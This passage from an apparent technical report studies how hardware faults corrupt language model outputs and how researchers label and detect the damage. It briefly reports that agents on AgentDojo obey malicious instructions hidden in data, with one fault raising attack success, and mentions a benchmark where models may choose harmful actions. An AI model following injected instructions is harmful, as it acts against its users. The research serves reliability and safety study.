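where MSE is the average squared difference in brightness between the faulted image and the fault-free one, on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher score means a smaller difference. The researchers set the limit at 30, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels. In their examples, an image with a score of 11.37 counted as egregious and one with 44.79 as tolerable. The typical errors in these images are about 69 levels and 1.5 levels.

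Researchers injected 1,000 faults into each of six programs that decode images, video or speech. On average, 6.4% of faults caused egregious corruption, 42.8% caused tolerable changes, 22.5% crashed the program, and 28.3% had no effect. Counting every changed output as a failure would have raised the failure rate from 6.4% to 49.2%. The limit on what counts as tolerable is a choice, however, and the researchers point out that it depends on the user.

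PSNR works reasonably well because brightness is a quantity, and an image usually stays recognisable if every pixel is slightly wrong. Words have no comparable scale. In the ferry notice, changing a single word could be harmless or could make a passenger miss the ferry.

Images can pose the same problem when they contain information that a reader needs exactly. Suppose a fault flips 400 pixels between black and white in a million-pixel image. This could alter a digit on a road sign, but the PSNR would still be about 34 dB, so the image would pass.

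For language models, *ReaLM* sets limits on average performance. Its hardware design recomputes a result only when the errors are likely to matter, and the researchers chose to accept an accuracy loss of 0.5% or an increase of 0.3 in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a test text. These limits are useful for saving energy, but they can't be used to decide which individual outputs are acceptable. If accuracy on 1,000 questions falls by half a percentage point, the net loss is five right answers, and a wrong film title counts the same as a wrong dose.

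A limit for individual texts would have to depend on their content. For a medicine leaflet, it might allow any number of synonyms but no change to a dose or warning. Someone would have to write such rules for each use, and a program or a person would still have to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing.

### Agents that recover from malformed calls

An agent has more opportunities to recover than a model that writes a single answer, because it can see the results of its actions and try again. Rubey and colleagues tested this in 6,814 runs, of which more than 2,400 were clean and more than 4,300 had a fault. The runs covered 218 tasks from three benchmarks:

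- HomeBench, in which the model turns requests into commands for a smart home.
- AgentDojo, in which an agent uses tools to complete tasks and may read malicious instructions hidden in the data.
- Agentic Misalignment, which puts the model in situations where it could choose a harmful action.

Qwen3.6-27B ran on all three benchmarks, and Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B ran on the last two. Each task was repeated 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one.

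An agent recovers when it completes the user's task despite a malformed tool call or a token storm, the endless repetition of one token. Recovery was measured only on AgentDojo, where an agent can take several turns.

| Model | Malformed calls | Recovery | Token storms | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

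Besides checking a call against the tool's specification, an agent sometimes noticed that its intended change hadn't happened and issued a corrected call. It couldn't do this after a token storm, because the output contained no valid action and the benchmark ended the run.

The paper's table describes the error rates as shares of runs, but its text describes the malformed calls as a share of all tool calls. The text is probably right. If 61.4% of Qwen3.8's runs with faults had contained a malformed call and only 25.9% of those had succeeded, its success rate could have been at most 54.5%, but the reported rate is 57.0%. Faults didn't lower the model's success rate, which was 51.0% without them, so they probably didn't cause most of its malformed calls. A count of malformed calls in the clean runs would show how many were ordinary mistakes.

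### Costs and risks behind a correct result

Faults can also make outputs longer, which success rates don't measure. On HomeBench, the share of exactly correct outputs fell from 75.6% to 71.4% with faults, but the average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across all three benchmarks, Qwen3.6 wrote 38.0% more tokens with faults.

Most of the extra tokens seem to come from failures, although Rubey and colleagues describe them as tokens spent on recovery. Runs with token storms account for 96.0% of the extra tokens, and no AgentDojo run recovered from a storm. The median output length grew by only 3.8% to 16.6%, depending on the benchmark.

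*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in the game Minecraft, gives clearer evidence that errors can slow runs that still succeed. A language model plans the task, and a smaller network, the controller, chooses each action. As the error rate rose, the agents succeeded less often, and even their successful runs took more steps on average. An agent that wanders before it finds a tree still gets its wood, but it uses more time and energy.

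The controller tolerated far more errors than the planner. Its success rate dropped noticeably at a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁴, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the planner. The controller acts again at every step, so it can correct a bad move, and several moves may be equally good while the agent is exploring. The planner normally runs once, and one wrong instruction can misdirect the agent for hundreds of steps. The planner was also more sensitive because a few of its internal numbers are very large, which makes normalisation more vulnerable to errors.

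Some faults change the content of an agent's actions but not their format, as with the misread number and the unjustified transaction update mentioned earlier. In another of Rubey and colleagues' examples, an agent sent a warning to the wrong recipient. All three actions were valid in form, so the software had no basis for rejecting them. The study doesn't give a rate for such errors.

A fault can also affect how an agent responds to malicious instructions, but on AgentDojo the average success rate of these attacks hardly changed. It went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8 and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite. The comparison included only pairs of runs in which the agent had completed the user's task and had received the malicious instruction, so that broken agents were not counted as secure.

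They then chose one fault that had led to a successful attack and repeated all the AgentDojo tasks with it. The attack success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while success on the users' own tasks rose slightly, from 56.0% to 58.0%. In tasks that used the messaging service Slack, attack success rose from 57.0% to 92.0%.

The researchers selected this fault for its effect, so it isn't typical. The increase is also uncertain if the number of attacks was small. With 100 attacks in each condition, for example, the 12-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points in a simple comparison. But someone who checked only whether the agent completed its tasks would have classified this fault as harmless.

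## Labelling outputs automatically against the fault-free text

A large fault-injection experiment can produce thousands of altered outputs, too many for a few people to read. In a laboratory, researchers have the fault-free text for every output, so a program can compare the two texts and assign a class. Some comparison methods fail to detect changes in meaning, and others classify harmless rewording as damage.

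### Exact match and word overlap

The simplest method is exact match. Like the token rule, it reports any difference, so it gives a paraphrase and a wrong number the same label. Many programs ignore capitalization and extra spaces. This is safe for most prose but not for Python code, where the spaces at the start of a line determine which lines belong together.

Overlap measures count shared words. If the faulted output has *m* words, the fault-free output has *n* and they share *k*, the usual score is

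$$P = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

Chai and colleagues reported one such measure, ROUGE-1, alongside accuracy and perplexity. The table applies the formula to the example from the *FT2* talk by Sun and colleagues, where the fault-free output is "Victoria has about 63,519 full-time teachers." The first two outputs come from the talk, and the other two are invented.

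| Output with a fault | Shared words | F1 | Right number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of full-time teachers in Victoria is 63,519. | 4 | 0.53 | Yes |
| The number is 1548. | 0 | 0 | No |
| Victoria has about 1,548 full-time teachers. | 5 | 0.83 | No |
| There are roughly 63,519 teachers working full time in Victoria. | 3 | 0.38 | Yes |

The score ranks the talk's two outputs correctly, but only because the wrong answer happened to use different words. The third output keeps the sentence and changes the number, so it shares five of its six words with the fault-free text. The fourth has the right number but shares only three words. Any cut-off low enough to accept this harmless paraphrase would also accept the wrong number. Splitting words at hyphens and commas changes the scores of the last two outputs to 0.75 and 0.63, but the harmful one still scores higher.

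This is a serious weakness for fault studies, because a small error often replaces one likely token with another and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

BLEU looks at runs of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *pₙ* is the share of the output's *n*-word runs that also occur in the comparison text, and *B* lowers the score of outputs that are too short. None of the four outputs shares a run of four words with the fault-free text, so *p*₄ is zero and all four score 0. A small correction can avoid these zeros, but BLEU works better as an average over a whole test set than as a label for one sentence.

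Measures that ignore word order can also miss changes in meaning. For example, "Ana paid Ben" and "Ben paid Ana" have a perfect word overlap. *BALAR* (2026) points out that when a program counts shared characters instead of words, even a random shuffle of the right answer can get a perfect score. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) notes that a text can share its keywords with the target and still contradict it through a negation or a reversal of cause and effect.

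### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity, one of the two measures in the 2023 study of corrupted outputs, compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network called an encoder produces from texts. For embeddings *u* and *v*,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Because encoders learn which words have similar uses, replacing "roughly" with "about" should lower the score only slightly. But changing a fact may also lower it only slightly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared 1,000 correct answers with copies in which only the key fact was different, and found an average similarity of 0.91. Similarity scores computed from a language model's internal numbers did no better. Pairs such as "Paris is the capital" and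 "Madrid is the capital" averaged 0.87, apparently because they end in the same words.

The three researchers then trained an encoder to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the question and answer together as input. They tested it on a related task, in which a program samples several answers from a model and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The encoder improved the results in 120 of 126 settings.

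It would suit the final-answer rule better than the three-class scheme, because its training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. If the question is when the last ferry leaves, "9 pm, from Pier 2" and "9 pm, from Pier 3" are both correct about the time, so the encoder may well give them a high similarity.

### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers have trained small language models to classify whether one statement entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled neutral. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. This is close to this report's definition of "same in meaning" for statements.

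Checking both directions also shows how the meaning changed. In the table, the fault-free output is "The last ferry leaves at 9 pm from Pier 2."

| Output with a fault | Fault-free entails faulted? | Faulted entails fault-free? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final ferry departs from Pier 2 at 9 pm. | Yes | Yes | None |
| The last ferry leaves at 9 pm. | Yes | Neutral | Something is missing |
| The last ferry leaves at 9 pm from Pier 2 and takes bicycles. | Neutral | Yes | Something is new |
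| The last ferry leaves at 9 pm from Pier 3. | Contradiction | Contradiction | A detail conflicts |

This test can tell an omission from a changed detail, which the categories for distorted and subtly wrong answers can't do. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) uses the two directions in the same way to tell equivalent answers from incomplete ones.

Some studies use a looser rule. *BALAR* counts two answers as equivalent if one entails the other and the reverse direction is neutral, because such answers are often correct and omit only minor details. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* uses the higher of the entailment scores in the two directions, but does not present this as a strict test of equivalence. Under either rule, a medicine leaflet that has lost its warning about alcohol could count as unchanged.

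Entailment models tend to reject harmless rewording. When Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers, such as "It is Paris", with much longer ones that had the same meaning, the average score was only 0.29. Pairs of a full sentence and a bare name scored 0.27. These models were trained mostly on complete, well-formed sentences, so they handle fragments poorly. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* addresses this by first turning each question and answer into a full statement.

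Expressions of doubt are another problem, since an entailment model can label "almost impossible" as contradicting an answer that the phrase supports. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) removes such expressions before the comparison. That wouldn't be suitable for labelling faults, because losing the word "probably" changes an output's meaning, and this step would hide the change.

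In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) compared several methods with human labels. They collected 3,000 answers from five models, and people judged whether each one matched a reference answer.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 28.5% |
| BERTScore, which compares word embeddings | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to compare the answers | 56.2% |
| Entailment | 83.6% |
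| GPT-4o, asked to compare the answers | 83.6% |
| Entailment plus a search for the exact reference text | 84.5% |

The published scores imply that people accepted about 72% of the answers, so a program that accepted everything would have been right 72% of the time. This makes 84% less impressive than it looks. The study also puts word overlap at an unusual disadvantage, because it compared long answers with very short references. A faulted output and its fault-free copy are usually closer in length. The study checked entailment in only one direction, so it doesn't show how well the two-way test works.

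### Parsing and running code

For code, a parser or compiler can check the form, and tests can check what the program does. Wen and colleagues ran the test suites that come with their programming problems and reported pass@1, the share of problems the model solves with its first program.

However, a test suite compares a program with what the task requires, so it can't show whether a fault changed a program that was already wrong. Researchers can find out by running the faulted and fault-free programs on the same inputs and comparing what they return. In the earlier example, where a function adds price and quantity instead of multiplying them, a random pair of whole numbers from 1 to 100 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the mistake.

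Running code can still miss a change of meaning, and it can make a harmless change look harmful if the program prints the time or uses random numbers. Researchers need to hold both constant across the runs they compare, and set a time limit for programs that never finish.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a large language model, called a judge, to compare the texts. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes four common kinds of request: give a score, answer yes or no, choose the better of two texts, or pick from several options. The last kind fits the three classes best. Asking which text is better would be a mistake, because a fault can change the meaning of a text and still improve it.

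The instructions must also match the class definitions. The prompt in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* includes examples for the judge, such as "Honolulu" and "Hawaii", which are not equivalent answers to where Barack Obama was born. It also includes an instruction to ignore expressions of doubt, so "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" counts as equivalent to "Bill Clinton". A prompt for labelling faults should leave that instruction out.

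Early LLM judges were poor at finding factual errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a person planted errors in good answers to questions that mostly concerned Korean culture. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found 9 of 54 errors when shown only the altered answer. With the original beside it, they found 26 and 32 respectively. They also gave made-up reasons for preferring one text in 13 and 16 cases.

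A newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did far better at a similar task. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) made small harmful edits to answers about programming, mathematics and logic, then asked the model which version was better.

| Planted error | Judge chose the original |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | 96.6% |
| Essential detail removed | 98.7% |
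| Name, number or other key item swapped | 99.4% |
| Logical condition reversed | 99.2% |

The two studies used different languages and subjects, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. Choosing the better text is also easier than naming what is wrong with the other one.

The same judge did much worse when the texts differed in many ways. Another model rewrote the damaged answers twice, once with a user's feedback and once without. In 205 cases, only the rewrite with feedback repaired the error, and the judge preferred that rewrite in 54.6% of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to favour changes of style. Faulted outputs include both kinds of difference. If a fault changes one name near the end, the two texts differ only slightly, as with the small edits, but a fault near the beginning can lead to a completely different text.

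#### Omissions and wrong values

Judges find missing information especially hard to notice when they have no complete version to compare with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on medical notes written from recorded consultations. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and the judges achieved 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Detection of omissions recovered when the researchers split the task into two steps, first listing the facts in the consultation and then checking the note for each one.

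The high score for omissions in the Gemini test suggests that labelling against a fault-free text is easier, since the judge saw the complete and incomplete versions side by side. For long outputs, it is still a sensible precaution for the judge to list the facts in the fault-free text and look for each in the faulted one, then do the reverse to find additions.

Wrong values are difficult too. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct agent runs on a simulated hospital record system. Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty runs separately. To avoid rewarding a judge that flags everything, the study measures

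$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

where *b*₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, *b*₀₁ the number in which it flagged only the correct one, and *n* the number of pairs. With the full record of each run, the average was 0.75. For values that contradicted the patient's record, it was only 0.45. In a review of 40 verdicts that called a faulty run safe, nine explanations mentioned the contradiction and still accepted the run.

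Ghafouri also tested a checker that applies fixed rules, and its weaknesses were different:

| Planted error | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| Value that contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds of error | 71% | 87% |

Together, a plain comparison of numbers and a judge found 97% of the errors, which is a good reason to use both.

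#### When the fault-free text is false

The fault-free output can be wrong, which makes some language model judges less accurate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked judges whether new answers agreed with the false references. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy fell most when the answer and the reference contained the same false information, and judges often rejected the match. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three points on every data set.

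Suppose the fault-free output gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and the faulted output says the same in other words. A judge that confuses correctness with meaning may label the pair as changed because the answer is wrong. The prompt should ask about meaning, not correctness. But the usual prompt improvements did not solve the problem for Lee and colleagues, so the choice of judge probably matters more.

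Some judges' verdicts also depend on the order of the texts. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on choosing between good answers and damaged copies, showing it each pair in both orders. The model chose correctly 81.5% of the time in English, but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original answers per language, but running each comparison in both orders is an easy safeguard.

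Fine-grained labels are less reliable than coarse ones. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi et al., 2025) asked models to name the main problem in 297 faulty outputs, and the best models agreed with a human expert about two-thirds of the time. A judge that reliably detects changes in meaning may therefore still be poor at telling a wrong number from a wrong derivation.

### A labelling pipeline

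The methods work best in sequence, with the cheap and certain checks first:

| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact match | Compares the two token sequences | Identical outputs are unchanged |
| 2. Form | Parses code and tool calls, and checks prose for repetition, the wrong language and sudden endings | New defects mean syntactic corruption |
| 3. Numbers and names | Extracts numbers, units, dates and names from both texts and compares them | Differences go on record for the later steps |
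| 4. Two-way entailment | Compares the texts in both directions, with the question as context | Clear cases get a label if step 3 found no difference |
| 5. Judge | Lists and compares the facts, with the texts in both orders | Consistent verdicts become labels |
| 6. People | Read the unresolved pairs and a random sample of the rest | Final labels and error rates |

The third step shouldn't assign labels by itself. A program may not recognise that "a dozen pens" and "12 pens" are the same quantity, or that 9 pm and 21:00 are the same time. The numbers can also match when the meaning differs, as in "3 adults and 5 children" and "5 adults and 3 children". The step is useful for pointing the judge to a value that it might otherwise overlook.

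"Victoria has about 1,548 full-time teachers" passes the form check, but its number differs from the one in the fault-free text, so it goes to the judge, which should label it semantic corruption. "The number is 1548" is handled the same way, although the judge also needs the question, because the output doesn't include what the number refers to. The paraphrase with "roughly 63,519" has the right number and should pass the entailment test in both directions.

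The talk's harmless rewording is harder to label because it omits the word "about". A strict entailment model might accept that exactly 63,519 implies about 63,519 but not the reverse. The judge needs a rule for small differences in precision, which the researchers should write before they see the results.

They should also fix the judge's instructions and model version in advance, because the wording greatly affected the labels in the earlier experiment with planted reasoning errors.

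### A mistake that only reading revealed

Automatic labels can look consistent and still be meaningless. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case that began with a token limit. One program generated wrong answers in Turkish and asked judges to compare them with correct ones. It limited both tasks to five tokens, which was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but not for a model to write an answer.

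One judge then chose the correct answer in only 64% of Turkish pairs, compared with 96% in English. The gap appeared with 50 pairs and again with 500. It disappeared when a different model wrote the wrong answers, because that model did not have the same limit. The result had seemed to confirm that the first model's texts were especially hard to judge.

Ballı found the explanation only after reading the texts. Of the supposed wrong answers, 81.0% were the beginnings of phrases like "Of course", 12.2% were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. With a proper limit, 98.8% were valid, and the judge chose correctly in all 80 test pairs.

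A similar mistake in a fault-injection study could be harder to notice. If a length limit cut off the clean and faulted outputs after a few words, most pairs would be identical. Exact match would correctly label them unchanged, and the model would appear very resilient.

Reading a few outputs from each condition before calculating anything would reveal such a problem. If a share *p* of the texts is defective, the number needed to see at least one with confidence *C* is

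$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If 30% of texts are defective, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one defective text, and Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20. But if a defect affects only 1% of texts, the same chance of finding it requires reading 459, so a quick reading finds breakdowns but not occasional labelling errors.

### Checking the labels against people

To measure those errors, at least two people should independently label a random sample of pairs. They shouldn't see the program's labels or know whether the second text came from a run with a fault, because someone who expects damage may mistake an ordinary paraphrase for it.

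Raw agreement can be misleading when one class is common. If 90% of the altered outputs are harmless, a program that labels everything harmless agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the program that labels everything harmless, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0.

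*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.877 between two people who checked 100 answers, and 0.936 between the people and a judge. The second figure excludes the answers the two people disagreed on. Those are probably the hardest to label, so the judge's kappa is higher than it would be on the whole sample. It would be fairer to have a third person settle the disagreements and to keep all 100 answers.

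A judge that agrees well with humans on planted errors may agree poorly with them on real ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how well a judge agreed with humans about whether a rewrite had solved a problem. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for problems from real conversations. Researchers who label faulted outputs should therefore check the judge on a sample from their own experiment.

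Even a high kappa can hide a weakness in one class. Here is an invented result for 300 altered outputs:

| Human label | Program: syntactic | Program: semantic | Program: same meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic corruption | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Semantic corruption | 4 | 64 | 12 | 80 |
| Same in meaning | 1 | 9 | 150 | 160 |

The program's labels match people's labels on 90% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.84. But it labels 12 of the 80 changes of meaning (15%) as harmless, and these errors matter most. A study should report a table like this one, or at least the error rate for each class.

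The error rates also make it possible to correct the totals. If the program finds a share *s* of the true semantic corruptions, wrongly applies that label to a share *a* of the other outputs, and labels a share *q* of all outputs as semantic corruption, the true share is about

$$\frac{q - a}{s - a}$$

In the table, *s* is 64/80, or 80%, and *a* is 11/220, or 5%. If the program labels 14% of 10,000 outputs from the same experiment as semantic corruption, the corrected estimate is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. The correction may be wrong for a different model or type of fault, because the program's error rates may differ.

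When harmful changes are rare, a random sample may contain too few to measure. Researchers can instead sample separately from the outputs given each label, but they must then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a program labels 9,000 outputs as harmless and 1,000 as changed in meaning, and people read 100 from each group. They find 5 wrong labels in the harmless group and 10 in the other. This suggests that the program found about 900 real changes and missed about 450, a third of the total, although 95% of its "harmless" labels are right. Because people read only 100 of the outputs labelled harmless, the number missed could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,000.

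### Pairs of clean runs as controls

The sample should also include pairs of texts from two fault-free runs. The study by Rubey and colleagues has 8 to 13 fault-free runs per task, which would provide 28 to 78 such pairs per task. If these runs produce identical texts, the pairs test only the first step of the pipeline. Testing the later steps requires fault-free texts that differ, for example texts from runs with different batch sizes.

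These pairs measure how often the whole procedure reports a change of meaning when there was no fault. This rate includes both the judge's mistakes and any real differences in meaning between two clean runs. As with changes of wording, researchers can subtract it from the rate for faulted pairs.

To find the judge's false alarms, researchers need edits known to be harmless. Ghafouri made 60 controls by reordering fields in a request or adding a zero to the end of a decimal. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses paraphrases and changes of layout and length that should leave a judge's verdict the same, as well as edits that should reverse it. A judge that passes only the tests where the verdict should reverse may be reporting every difference it finds.

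## Who can notice a corrupted output in use

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets a single text and has no fault-free copy to compare it with. Whether that person notices a corruption depends on what the fault changed, what the person knows and what other information is at hand. The detectability of a corruption *c* is therefore relative to an observer *o* who has information *I*:

$$D(c, o, I) = P(o \text{ flags the output} \mid c, I)$$

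An observer who flags every output would score a perfect 1, so the score means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of fault-free outputs that the observer flags.

### Four observers

The table shows who would probably notice four invented corruptions. The operator is the company that runs the model. It handles many requests but reads few of them.

| Corruption | Reader | Expert | Parser | Operator |
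|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill lists the right prices but the wrong total | Yes, by adding up | Yes | No | Only if many totals are wrong |
| A leaflet gives a dose of four tablets instead of two | Only with the packet | Yes, if four is unusual | No | No |
| One line of a 5,000-line log lacks a bracket | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes, by counting parser errors |
| An English answer contains a Thai word | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with a check for unexpected characters |

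Anyone with a calculator can find the wrong total, which is semantic corruption, but a person scrolling through the log would probably overlook the missing bracket, which is syntactic. UBC's point that changes of meaning are harder to detect is true for a parser but not for every observer, so a study should record detectability separately from the class of corruption.

Expertise helps only when the corrupted detail is implausible. A pharmacist will question a dose of four tablets if people normally take two, but knows no more than anyone else about when the last ferry leaves. A parser is more reliable than a person at checking all 5,000 lines, but it can't catch an error in a well-formed output. One of Rubey and colleagues' agents sent a warning to the wrong person in a well-formed tool call, which a parser would accept.

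An observer with a trusted copy of the model can check far more. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a check for customers who want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The customer also needs the seed, a number that fixes the random draws used in sampling. The trusted copy reads the prompt and the finished output in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than writing the text again. At each position, the program works out which token *v* the copy would have chosen and compares it with the token *t* in the output:

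$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

Here *z* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number the seed produces for it, and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness counts. If the tokens agree, *δ* is 0. Rounding could easily produce a gap of 0.02, but not one of 15.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method could tell almost perfectly when a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the key-value cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because minor changes like this often leave over 95% of tokens the same.

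A computation fault may produce only one wrong token for the observer to find. The trusted copy reads the output with the mistake included, so the tokens after it may all match again. If the wrong token was almost as likely as the right one, as with many fluent mistakes, the gap will be small and look like rounding. Karvonen and colleagues simulated something similar with a sampler that, 1% of the time, picked at random between the two most likely tokens. For a 30-billion-weight model, their standard score could not distinguish this from the normal differences between types of GPU. Giving more weight to rare large gaps solved the problem in their test, but it wouldn't help with a single near tie.

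### ChatGPT in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started writing nonsense. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes answers with nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, and Gizmodo reported that users were posting screenshots of the answers.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an optimisation released that day. The programs that do the model's arithmetic produced wrong results on certain GPU configurations, so the model chose the wrong tokens. OpenAI announced an investigation on its status page and, seven minutes later, reported that it had identified the issue. It marked the incident as resolved the next day.

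Seven minutes is not the full time to diagnosis, because the page doesn't give the time of the first bad answer or the time engineers started work. It refers to "reports of unexpected responses" and mentions no automatic alarm. Anyone could see that these answers were broken, and one recent change was an obvious possible cause.

### Claude in August and September 2025

A failure at Anthropic took much longer to sort out. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its Claude models:

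| Bug | Effect on answers | Began | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Lower quality | 5 August | 4 September |
| A misconfiguration made unsuitable tokens very likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely token | Lower quality | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

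The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

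Users began complaining in early August, but this looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status log for the incident, reported that the company had found the causes.

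A person who receives an English answer with a Thai greeting in the middle will easily notice it, but a benchmark that checks only final answers can miss it. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, which takes few resources to run and would have been useful from the start.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they removed the new code there as a precaution.

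In spring 2026, users of Claude Code also reported problems that neither Anthropic's evaluations nor staff who used the product reproduced at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three product changes, including one that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft up to February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Users often reported the incidents in which a request succeeded but the answer was bad. Some of the difference may be due to the age of the services, since nearly half of the generative ones were still in development or preview.

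### What carries over to bit flips

All these production failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from software, but hardware faults can look the same to a user. Chen and colleagues mention faulty GPUs that produced gibberish, and the stray characters resemble the mixed languages that researchers have seen after bit flips. The signs that users and parsers can notice should therefore apply fairly well to hardware faults too, because they depend on the text, not on what corrupted it.

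User complaints are less helpful for diagnosing computation faults than for diagnosing software bugs. A software bug usually affects many people until someone fixes it, so complaints accumulate and engineers can undo recent changes to see which one was responsible. A computation fault may spoil only one answer, and the user will probably get a good one by asking again. A single complaint about the fault looks just like a complaint about an ordinary model mistake.

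A flipped weight is more like the routing bug, because it can affect any request that reaches the damaged server. It may barely change the operator's overall averages, but comparing servers could reveal it.

Permanent chip defects also cause silent corruption. In a post about its AI hardware, Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Small deviations are harder to detect than large ones and can require measurements at every stage of the calculation and the work of hundreds of engineers. One of Meta's testing programs covers all its servers every 45 to 60 days, so a defective chip could produce wrong answers for weeks between tests. Another runs short tests alongside normal work and covers the servers within days.

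### Locating a silent error with Ekka

A reader can notice that an answer is wrong without knowing what caused the error. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a food order with $20 of items, a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip, which should total $29. With a bug in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, a Gemma 3 model listed item costs of $15, $3 and $2, then added them as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and gave a total of $100. A careful reader could reject this answer without seeing the correct one, but developers took three months to find the cause, according to the project's web page, *Ekka* (2026). vLLM was limiting how much earlier text the model could use in every layer, when it should have done so in only five of every six.

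Ekka automates the search by comparing the faulty system with a trusted implementation of the same model. It works in three steps:

1. A language model matches the parts of the two systems. This takes some care, because one system may do in a single operation what the other does in three.
2. The language model writes code that puts the intermediate results of matching parts into the same format.
3. Ekka measures how far each pair of results differs and looks for the first part after which the difference stays large. A brief spike is more likely to come from a mistake in the matching.

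Two correct systems also differ slightly because of rounding, so the third step uses a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

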